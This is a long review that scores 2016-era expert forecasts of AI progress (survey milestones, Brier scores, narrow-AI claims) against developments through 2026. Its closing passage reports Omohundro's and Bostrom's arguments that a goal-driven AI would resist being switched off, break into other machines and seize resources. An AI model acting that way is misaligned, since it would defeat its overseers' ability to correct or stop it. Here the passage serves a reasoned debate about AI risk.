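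Grace and colleagues defined HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Averaging the respondents' probabilities gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. Estimates varied widely. The average reached 50% after 30 years among researchers with a first degree from Asia, and after 74 years among those with one from North America.

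Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 122 years away, about three quarters of a century later than the date given by those asked about tasks. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves outright, but chance alone is unlikely to have put people with such different views in the two groups. The difference seems to come from the wording of the question.

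Even the order of the numbers mattered. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and asked the other half for the probability after a given number of years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, reports a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI in the first half. In the second half the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. Had the two halves held the same views and answered consistently, it would have been 50%. (This neat comparison exists because of a typo. The form was supposed to ask about 50 years.)

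The effect also changes what the researchers predicted for the 32 tasks. Each researcher saw four tasks at random and estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. The median date for a 50% chance fell within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks among people who gave years, while the median chance within ten years reached 50% for only 16 tasks among people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answer and got 20 tasks.

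Asking respondents for probabilities rather than years produced later forecasts for some tasks but not others, although AI Impacts describes the effect as consistent. For 15 tasks, the respondents asked for years put a 50% chance at exactly ten years. The other half, asked for probabilities, gave a ten-year chance below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which way of asking gives better predictions.

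### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, was the first to give the task forecasts a Brier score, on which always saying 50% scores 0.25. He used the half of the respondents who had given years. About six and a half years had passed by February 2023, but a task counted as feasible if a laboratory could complete it in under a year, so he subtracted a year and scored what the researchers had expected after 5.5 years.

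Levermore had only three points for each task, the median estimates of how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. For writing simple Python programs these were 3, 10 and 20 years, so the chance at 5.5 years was between 10% and 50%, and he rounded it down to 10%. He rounded tasks that had not yet reached 10% up to 10%. This put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, winning the World Series of Poker, at 90%.

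Then he judged what had happened. He counted 10 of the 32 tasks as done, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, against the roughly nine that the forecasts implied. Six of the ten were tasks he had rounded down to 10%, including the Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended factual questions. His verdicts and roundings lead to this sum:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

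The first term, for the six successes at 10%, makes up more than two thirds of the total. The remaining terms are, in order, for the 18 failures at 10%, the seven tasks at 50%, and poker.

The post has two versions. One gives a score of 0.19, while in the other Levermore (2023) gives 0.21, which the sum reproduces. Both versions also include altered forecasts, to test whether the researchers would have done better by being more or less optimistic.

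| Forecasts | 0.19 version | 0.21 version |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well, both on the overall pace and on which areas would move fastest. He warned that rounding down had probably treated them unfairly. A rough check is to draw a straight line between each pair of points in the published medians and read off the chance at 5.5 years. This gives a score of 0.22, almost unchanged, because the rounding had hurt the researchers on tasks that succeeded and helped them on tasks that failed. Making the predicted waits 1.5 times longer gives 0.23, and making them 1.5 times shorter gives 0.25.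 The original forecasts still score best, but by much smaller margins than Levermore found.

His evidence that researchers knew which tasks AI would master first is weaker than it looks. His score of 0.31 for shuffled forecasts comes from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is about 0.27. Giving every task the same 30% chance, with no knowledge of the tasks, would have scored 0.215. So the researchers in effect predicted the right number of tasks but showed only a little knowledge of which ones they would be.

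A second count shows how much the score depends on the judge. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a follow-up survey by a team that overlapped with the first, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted only two milestones as met by 1 January 2022, when the 2016 forecasts had implied 3.92. They required a publicly reported achievement, and accepted a 2019 poker program and Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. A year later, Levermore counted five times as many milestones as met but marked the Atari task as not done.

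### Ten tasks after ten years

In 2023 Levermore could not use the answers given as probabilities, because the earliest date those respondents had been offered was ten years after the survey. That date has now passed, and these answers are the easiest to score because each respondent stated a chance for exactly that date, so no rounding is needed. The definition of feasibility also helps, because anything a laboratory did in the autumn of 2026 counts as something it could have done within a year of June 2026.

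The ten tasks below cover writing, code, mathematics, music, games and physical work. The verdicts on Python and factual questions come from Levermore, because a task that was feasible in 2023 is still feasible.

| Task | Median chance within ten years | Feasible by mid-2026? | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of them too | 5% | Probably | 0.90 | 0.00 |
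| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Yes | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | Yes | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Write simple algorithms in good Python | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | Disputed | 0.53 | 0.08 |
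| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Probably | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 90% | Not shown | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | Probably not | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 57.5% | Probably not | 0.18 | 0.33 |

#### Theorems and the Putnam

The theorem milestone was among the most ambitious in the survey. A system had to come up with theorems and "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". In half of the sample, the median researcher gave this a 5% chance within ten years and a 40% chance within fifty. The other half put a 50% chance fifty years away, in 2066.

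On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers covered 372 of these problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. At least three results were at the level that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for work at the frontier. They put the computing cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000.

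More than 200 solved problems in one batch is "routinely" by any human standard, even if the model failed on most of what it tried. The evidence for "autonomously" is OpenAI's statement, reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), that almost all of the results came from one AI agent and a single prompt. Results at Fields Medal level are certainly publishable in top journals. The last clause, on generating the theorems, is the weakest match because people had chosen the problems. When the model settled a special case, it may have been picking a statement that it could prove, which would partly meet the clause. The same laboratory could very likely have a system propose theorems as well within a year, though proposing ones that mathematicians find interesting is a separate skill. It seems fair to say that the forecast milestone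 has probably been reached, which makes the forecast too late. Counting from the middle of 2016 to October 2026, the time ratio for the fifty-year forecast is about 4.8.

A more famous proof fits the milestone less well because the work was not autonomous. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that he found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day volunteers had compiled it, confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and run it through several independent checkers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*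 (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified it as correct.

But nobody can read the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The survey's milestone specified "publishable in top mathematics journals today", meaning in 2016, and no journal of that year could have refereed or printed such a proof. The milestone evidently didn't allow for a theorem that was plainly true and hugely important but had no publishable proof.

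The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, with hard questions that have known solutions. A company whose model settles open research problems for a few hundred dollars each could surely match the best students on these, so the verdict is "yes" with high confidence, and the forecast was far too late. Researchers already expected this sooner when Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample in autumn 2019. The new sample's date for a 50% chance was 29.3 years earlier than the 2016 sample's for the Putnam, and 11.9 years earlier for theorems.

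Being able to prove theorems is not the same as being able to replace mathematicians. In the chart that made the survey famous, Grace and colleagues labelled this task "math research", next to jobs such as "AI researcher". AI Impacts later pointed out that the "-er" is crucial. "AI researcher" is a job, which includes many tasks, and respondents gave much later dates when asked about jobs. The two labels came from different questions, but readers who compared them could easily conclude that the experts thought AI research was harder than mathematics.

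#### An essay and a song

Levermore had marked the history essay as not done in early 2023. Chatbots now write such essays on request, about the whaling industry (the survey's example) or anything else. The essay also had to "pass plagiarism detectors", and software that searches for copied passages finds little to match because a chatbot's text is mostly new. A strict scorer might include newer programs that try to detect machine writing, but schools did not have those in 2016, and including them would stretch the original wording. The combined forecast was 9.6 years, or early 2026, which was right or slightly too late, depending on when after Levermore's check one thinks the essays became good enough.

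The song is harder to score. It had to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the system had to output it as a finished audio file. Programs that turn a short description into a complete song with vocals are in wide use. It is unclear whether any of their songs is good enough, because a place in the charts also depends on marketing and on who is singing. A scorer might accept a test in which listeners couldn't tell the machine's songs from recent hits, or might insist on a song that had charted without any human rewriting.

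The median researcher gave the song a 27.5% chance within ten years. That forecast scores (0.275 − 1)² = 0.53, which is poor, if the milestone counts as met, and (0.275 − 0)² = 0.08, which is good, if it doesn't. The scores differ only because of how "good enough" is read, since the researchers' beliefs and the state of machine-made music are the same in both cases. A forecast of 50%, which the other half of the sample in effect gave, would have scored 0.25 either way.

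Levermore disagreed with Zhang and colleagues about Atari, but the verdict makes no difference to the score because the forecast was 50%. Disputes matter when the forecast was confident, as with the 5% for theorems and the 90% for Angry Birds. The survey's most extreme forecast was a median 1% chance of a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. A scorer who thought the writing was good enough, and didn't require an actual best-seller, would give the researchers a penalty of 0.98.

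With the table's verdicts, the average score for the ten tasks is 0.46 without the song and 0.51 with it. Deciding every doubtful case in the researchers' favour lowers the average to 0.27, still slightly worse than answering 50% for every task. These averages don't represent the whole survey, because the ten tasks include its two worst misses in mathematics and its most confident forecast about games. Over all 32 tasks, the ten-year probabilities add up to 12.9 expected successes. Levermore's ten, the Putnam and the essay already make 12, and reassessing tasks such as translation would probably add more.

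### Text and mathematics against games and robots

The researchers predicted the overall pace reasonably well, but they nearly reversed the order of the tasks. The five tasks in the table that involve writing, answering questions, code or mathematics averaged a forecast of 27%, and all five are feasible or probably feasible. The four that involve games or robots averaged 63%, and only Atari has probably been achieved. Levermore had already judged in 2023 that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

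Researchers may have answered this way partly because they expected the areas that were moving fastest to keep doing so. The survey opened seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and programs that learned Atari games from the screen were among the most discussed results in the field. Language programs were much less impressive. However, the survey contains no direct evidence of the researchers' reasons.

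The delays in games and in robotics probably differ in kind. The researchers expected an even chance of success at Angry Birds within about three or four years, and Levermore found no program that had met the milestone by 2023. But the survey question was whether a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, and those laboratories had little reason to try once language models became their main business. The 90% forecast may well have been right about what was possible, since the lack of a public success is weak evidence against it when hardly anyone was trying.

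Companies selling humanoid robots for the home are working hard on laundry, and they would have good reason to show customers a robot that folded shirts as fast as a shop assistant. The best-known of these robots still relies on remote human operators for part of its housework, so the laundry milestone has probably not been met. Robots do fold clothes in demonstrations, so this verdict could be wrong, but with a forecast of 55%, reversing it would change the score only from 0.30 to 0.20. The researchers lose little by a forecast so close to even odds. Their mistake was to rate laundry folding eleven times as likely as winning the Putnam.

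### What is still open about HLMI

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not arrived under Grace and colleagues' definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Laundry alone rules it out, and a system that could prove every open conjecture but not assemble a LEGO set would also fall short. The 10% dates, 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2025 in Grace and colleagues', have both passed. This is only weak evidence against the forecasts, since each left a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by then. The 50% dates, 2040 and 2061 respectively, are still in the future.

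The surveys give little support for using the errors on mathematics to correct the HLMI date from 2061 to 2030 or so. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's dates for the milestones and their dates for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2019, forecasts moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys. Yet the year given a 50% chance of HLMI, calculated the same way for both surveys, moved from 2058 to 2060, even though the later survey asked about an easier version that covered only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Among the 49 researchers who answered the HLMI question both times, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change is too uncertain in so small a group to mean much. Researchers seem to have treated progress on particular tasks and the arrival of HLMI as separate matters, and they may have been partly right, since robots are still behind.

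Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, a machine that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, could be met much sooner, but people could disagree about whether it had been. In retrospect, they thought it might have been better to specify whether this meant most of the professions that exist or the ones that most working people do. Software could meet one version years before the other, depending on how many of the jobs require manual work.

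## Claims that AI would stay narrow and need labelled data for each task

The 2016 survey of researchers covered 32 tasks separately, as if each would need its own system. That was reasonable, because getting a computer to do something new in those years generally meant building a new system and paying people to label new examples. Many writers described this, most of them accurately, and several also expected it to last.

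### Descriptions of 2016 and forecasts about later

The AI100 panel's remarks about years of specialised research and the lack of a general-purpose AI accurately described 2016. They held even for programs admired for their breadth, such as DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, which *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared with human players. A single design learned 49 games and played 29 of them at human level or better, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. For *Frostbite*, the network trained on 924 hours of play and still reached less than 10% of the level of a professional tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96%, also after hundreds of hours. Changing the colours of the objects or the goal of the game would have ruined the network's play until engineers retrained it.

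*What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016) also accurately described how much labelling such systems needed. Andrew Ng, who then led an AI team of some 1,200 people at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote that almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software turns an input A into a simple response B. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

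The White House published one forecast in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council defined "General AI" as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

| Source | Forecast | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | Uses of AI would grow in "similarly targeted applications", which implies that systems would stay specialised | 2030 | Too late (general systems came sooner), medium confidence |
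| AI100 | Some traditional forms of AI would re-emerge | "Next fifteen years" | Right, medium confidence |
| Ng | AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person under a second of thought | "Now or in the near future" | Right, medium confidence |
| National Science and Technology Council | No General AI | "At least decades"; 20 years in the cover letter | Still open |
| Lake and colleagues | More data and computing power might not be enough for human-like learning | None | Too vague to score |
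| LeCun and colleagues | Unsupervised learning would become far more important | "Longer term" | Right, high confidence |

The first row takes some interpretation. The panel went through eight areas of life on the assumption that each application would still have to be built separately in 2030, though it never wrote this. It expected growth in targeted uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Those uses did grow, so the literal sentence is correct, but the assumption behind it failed within about six years.

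### Labels that nobody had to write

The change began with a source of training examples that needed no labellers. If a program hides the last word of a sentence, the hidden word is the right answer, and any text will do. A language model applies this idea to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Training lowers the average loss over a text of T tokens:

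L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum, whereas a probability of 0.9 would add only 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights by the same backward calculation it would use for labelled photographs. To predict well across a large library, the model has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and some arithmetic, because each of these helps predict some of the tokens.

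Older programs also predicted words, by counting how often short sequences occurred. LeCun and colleagues explained that this method was limited because a vocabulary of V words allows about V^N sequences of N words. For 50,000 words and sequences of five, that is roughly 3 × 10²³, so most sequences never appear in any collection of text. A neural network instead represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, so what it learns about one word carries over to words like it.

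In the same 2015 review, they wrote that unsupervised learning, meaning learning from data without labels, had been "overshadowed by the successes of purely supervised learning". They expected it to become "far more important in the longer term", because people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, not by being told the name of every object. By 2020 the most capable language models got nearly all of their training this way. Some researchers prefer the term "self-supervised", because each token serves as the label for the text before it, but nobody has to be paid to label the text. The forecast is hard to fault on timing because it had no date, but it did go against the field's focus on supervised learning in 2015.

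LeCun and colleagues' more specific forecasts had mixed results. They were right on an important point, that systems that read sentences and documents would improve greatly once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. But they expected those systems to be recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which kept attention but dropped recurrence, and nearly all large language models since have used it or a close relative. For vision, LeCun and colleagues expected much of the progress to come from networks that learn by reinforcement which parts of an image to look at. Most successful image systems have instead processed the whole image.

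### Scale

Training text was plentiful, so developers could make the models much larger. A typical network in 2015 had perhaps hundreds of millions of weights. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Researchers found that the loss fell smoothly as they increased weights, text and computing power together, so they could estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it.

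The AI100 panel listed large-scale machine learning first among its eleven "hot" areas of research, and wrote that a major effort was going into making existing algorithms work on extremely large data sets. It didn't suggest that scale might make AI more general.

Lake and colleagues wrote that some researchers still hoped that bigger data sets, richer tasks and computing power "far beyond what has been tried out so far" would be sufficient. They thought this hope was worth exploring but were "not sure it is a realistic one". They reasoned that training changes the weights inside a fixed design, while the evolution of the brain also changed the design itself. Building the mind's basic equipment by adjusting weights alone, they argued, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

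A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' draft had reasonably objected to the *Frostbite* comparison because a human player has years of experience with related problems, while the network starts from nothing. They agreed and replied that this was their point. They wanted machines to have a similar head start, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's intentions, whether engineers built it in or the machine learned it. They suspected that simply training ordinary networks on many related tasks might not be enough.

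Pre-training on enormous amounts of text turned out to provide much of that head start. It is less clear that this is human-like learning, because children learn to hold a conversation without reading billions of pages. The criticism that machines need far more experience than people still holds. Lake and colleagues also hedged with "may" and "not sure", and they limited their argument to AI that aims to resemble human thinking. The table therefore marks the claim too vague to score, but a reader in 2016 who took it as advice against relying on scale would have been wrong.

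### One model, many tasks

GPT-3 could take on a new task without any new training. A user describes the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues, perhaps with two or three worked examples. If the prompt lists a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, the most likely continuation is the French for that word. If the next prompt contains a contract and a request for a summary, the model produces one with the same weights. A foundation model is a model trained once on broad data and then used for many different tasks.

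For work with text, prompting ended the "careful, unique construction" of 2016. A task that had needed a research team, a labelled collection and a year or more now often needed only a paragraph of instructions. Lake and colleagues had also pointed out that a person could adopt new goals in *Frostbite* on request, such as getting the lowest possible score, or beating a friend but only just, so as not to embarrass them, while a network of the time needed substantial retraining for each. A prompted model can be given a new goal in a sentence, at least for tasks it can do at all.

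The White House council's reasoning has aged worst. The council saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little headway over many decades. It added in a footnote that every narrow application seemed to need its own methods, which had made it "infeasible" to generalise from one of them. Language translation was among its examples of narrow AI. Researchers designed the transformer with translation in mind, and the general-purpose models grew out of that work, so they came more or less from expanding a narrow solution.

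### Human feedback and checkable answers

A model trained only to continue text is an awkward assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. OpenAI's remedy, which it described in early 2022 and used for ChatGPT that November, brought people back into training. They first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then they compared pairs of the model's own answers and marked the better one. A second network learned from these choices to give each answer a score r, so that

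P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores two points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give higher-scoring answers. The labels concern how to answer in general, so a few people's judgements about helpfulness and clarity affect what the model does on tasks that none of them saw.

Where a computer can check the answer, developers need fewer human judgements. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, R1's training method improves reasoning without labelled data by comparing groups of the model's outputs against fixed rules. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.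 Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempts get +1.73 and become more likely, while the failures get −0.58 and become less likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Describing this as training "without labelled data" is a slight overstatement, because a rule can only mark an answer if somebody has supplied the correct answer or a test for it.

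Ng's remark that there was "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence was a fair description of 2016, but progress since then has come through the A-to-B technique he was describing. A language model is an A-to-B system, with the text so far as A and the next token as B. Each token takes a fraction of a second. By producing thousands of them in a row, and learning which sequences lead to correct answers, the model can work through problems that take people hours.

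### How general the models of 2026 are

In early 2026 a single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.4% on a set of legal reasoning tasks and 88.2% on college-level questions that combine text with diagrams (the best human expert scored 88.6%). It also scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples. This result bears on Lake and colleagues' argument that AI lacked abilities such as learning a rule from very little evidence. Memorised questions can't explain all such scores, since GPT-5.1 got 73.4% on a test that uses court decisions issued after most models' training had finished.

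The same Stanford HAI survey shows how uneven these abilities are. Three of the tests below are for AI agents, which are models set up to work towards a given goal over many steps, using tools.

| Test | Task | Best AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks on realistic websites | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| OSWorld | 369 tasks with ordinary desktop software | 66.3% | about 72% |
| GAIA | Questions that need browsing, files and reasoning | 74.5% | 92% |
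| ClockBench | Reading 180 designs of analogue clock | 50.6% | about 90% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Household chores in simulated homes | 12.4% | Not given |

Progress on computer use has been fast. The best OSWorld score had been about 12% shortly before, and the best WebArena score was about 15% in 2023. Both benchmarks test generality fairly well, because the agent has to operate software that its developers did not build for it, and WebArena's graders check whether the website ended up in the right state, whatever route the agent took. However, the tasks are short, and the students who set the human score on OSWorld needed a median of about two minutes for each. Much longer assignments raise separate questions about goals.

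Such figures go out of date quickly, so any weakness in the table may have shrunk since the spring. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that can take mathematicians days, the best score rose from near zero in 2024 to 31.3% by the end of 2025.

#### Clocks and the one-second rule

Clock reading is a good test of Ng's rule because an adult needs little more than a glance to do it. GPT-5.4, the best model in March 2026, read about half of the clocks correctly. When models were wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

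That doesn't refute the rule, because Ng was writing about systems that a team builds for one purpose with plenty of labelled examples. Researchers have tried something close to this by giving models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thin hands. A larger effort might well succeed, since 5,000 is far below the tens or hundreds of thousands of images that Ng had suggested for a photo tagger. He also qualified his rule with "probably". One of his examples was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, which driverless cars carrying passengers now do routinely.

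Ng didn't write that tasks needing longer thought were safe from automation, though his rule is easy to misread that way. If he had, the verdict would be "too late" by a wide margin.

A year later, Ng broadened the rule in *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (Ng, 2017), a talk at an MIT conference. He dropped the word "mental" and applied the rule to "anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thinking". People pick up socks and put plates in a rack with less than a second of thought, but robots are still bad at these tasks, so this broader version was premature.

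#### The White House forecast

The National Science and Technology Council's definition of General AI covers only cognitive tasks, so physical clumsiness doesn't count in its favour, though the clocks do. John Holdren and Megan Smith, the officials who signed the cover letter, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, a period that ends in October 2036. No system had done so by December 2026.

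The council also presented "at least decades" as the consensus of private-sector experts. The consensus had exceptions, since the council's own footnote gave a range from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries away. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) then reported that such systems "are decades away", which dropped "at least" and turned a lower limit into an estimate, as happened with forecasts about Go.

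As a reason for caution, the council cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, when it actually took 40. Past overoptimism was a fair reason to doubt new optimistic forecasts, but it doesn't show which methods will work. The council's forecast may still prove right, but "very unlikely" looks overconfident halfway through the forecast period, because the main technical argument for it has failed.

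### What survives of the narrow view

A defender of the 2016 picture can fairly reply that human labour never left the training process but only changed form. People wrote the "unlabelled" text of the internet, which includes translated documents, exam questions with answers and programs with comments. In effect, millions of people had labelled data for their own reasons. Training also drew on human comparisons of answers and on expert marking. One collection that Stanford HAI describes contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems with grades from human markers, and is meant to help developers build automatic graders. One such grader already agrees closely with people, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between its scores and theirs on a related set of proofs.

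The reply is correct about human effort, but it doesn't show that each application needs separate work. Ng's photo labels were of little use for speech recognition, whereas the text that helps a model with law also helps it with tax.

The old description still fits robotics best. Each piece of training data requires a robot, or a detailed simulation of one, to perform the task, and both are slow and expensive. A standard test of robot arms supplies 100 demonstrations for each of its 18 tasks. The best system succeeds 89.4% of the time, but the tasks are short and simulated. The Chinese company AgiBot has had people remotely control about 100 humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day, partly to collect data. Researchers chose the chores in BEHAVIOR-1K by asking people what they wanted robots to do, and the winning team of 2025 fully completed 12.4% of them. Stanford HAI's summary calls these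 "real household tasks", but the homes were simulated, and a real kitchen would probably be harder. The first signs of generality have appeared in robotics too, as some newer models can fold laundry on different robots without retraining for each.

Specialised systems also still have an advantage on some tasks. Google DeepMind tested Veo 3, a video-generation model, on visual tasks it had not been trained for, such as finding the edges of objects, simulating floating objects and solving mazes. Veo 3 could do many of them to some degree, which suggests that a model can learn some intuitive physics from prediction alone, but purpose-built systems were still better at most individual tasks.

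#### The return of traditional AI

The AI100 panel thought researchers were neglecting older methods such as theorem proving, logic and planning. It expected some of these to come back as people realised the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning", in which one network handles everything from raw input to final output. LeCun and colleagues had taken almost the opposite view a year earlier, calling for new methods to replace rule-based handling of symbols with operations on large lists of numbers.

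Both were partly right. A language model itself only performs operations on lists of numbers, but developers now connect it to ordinary software such as search engines, calculators and programs that run code. In mathematics, the model often writes symbols that a rule-based proof checker then verifies line by line.

Planning shows why this is useful. In a 2025 comparison, researchers gave language models and LAMA, a traditional program that searches systematically through possible states, up to 45 problems in each of several domains. OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better than LAMA in some domains, solving 38 problems about making snacks for children to LAMA's 18. LAMA did better in others, such as transporting packages. The researchers then scrambled the names in the problems so that they no longer meant anything. GPT-5's score in a block-stacking domain fell to 12, while LAMA solved 28 with or without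 the scrambling because it doesn't rely on what words mean.

The evidence on the panel's reason is more mixed. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computing took days. A year later Gemini Deep Think solved five of six in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours, which showed that finding the proofs didn't require a formal language. When formal languages returned in 2026, they were used mainly to check proofs, which could run to millions of lines that nobody could read.

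The forecast therefore counts as right, but it was fairly safe, because AlphaGo had already combined neural networks with traditional search when it beat Lee Sedol six months before the panel reported. Robotics has also partly moved in the opposite direction, as its newer models use one network to turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements, instead of separate modules for seeing, planning and acting.

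## Claims that AI would have no goals of its own

Many researchers who described AI as narrow in 2014–2016 had a second reason not to fear it, which was that machines have no will. A model can do thousands of tasks and still do nothing until someone types a request, so the early arrival of general-purpose models doesn't settle whether the second reason was sound.

### Why a clever machine need not want anything

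Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the dystopian picture of AI was confused because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". In his view, people assumed that a smart enough computer would create its own goals and have its own will, but intelligence and free will were entirely different. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted him and other researchers with similar views. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, worried about trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations, but thought the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" was unrealistic.

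Etzioni claimed only that goals don't come automatically with intelligence. Rodney Brooks went further in a November 2014 essay for his company's blog, republished by Robohub, and argued that the methods of the day could not supply goals at all. He wrote that deep learning did not help give a machine "intent", or any overarching goals or "wants". His example was the Roomba, his previous company's vacuum cleaner, which he thought perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles over a spot where it detects the rattle of dirt, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

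He also thought that to be malevolent, a machine would need an intent to do harm, a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He considered each of these much harder than getting a winged machine to land on a branch, which engineers had only recently done, and he expected the work to take centuries.

The final argument is commercial. The Marginal Revolution post asked whether anyone would want a self-driving car that had opinions, asked for a raise or refused to enter certain neighbourhoods. If customers want obedient machines, companies have little reason to build any other kind.

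The argument, then, is that intelligence does not bring a will with it, current methods do not supply one, hardly anyone has a reason to add one, and an AI would need one to do serious harm. The AI100 panel stated the conclusion more cautiously. It wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that such machines were unlikely "in the near future". Etzioni and Brooks both sat on that panel, so its statement is not independent support for their view.

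### Why an assigned goal could be enough

Etzioni's opponents mostly agreed with him that intelligence and goals are separate. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But he disagreed with the last step of Etzioni's argument, that serious harm requires a will.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same case in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a robot built to play chess. He wrote that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they would help it win at chess. Stuart Russell made a similar argument in a November 2014 discussion on the website Edge.

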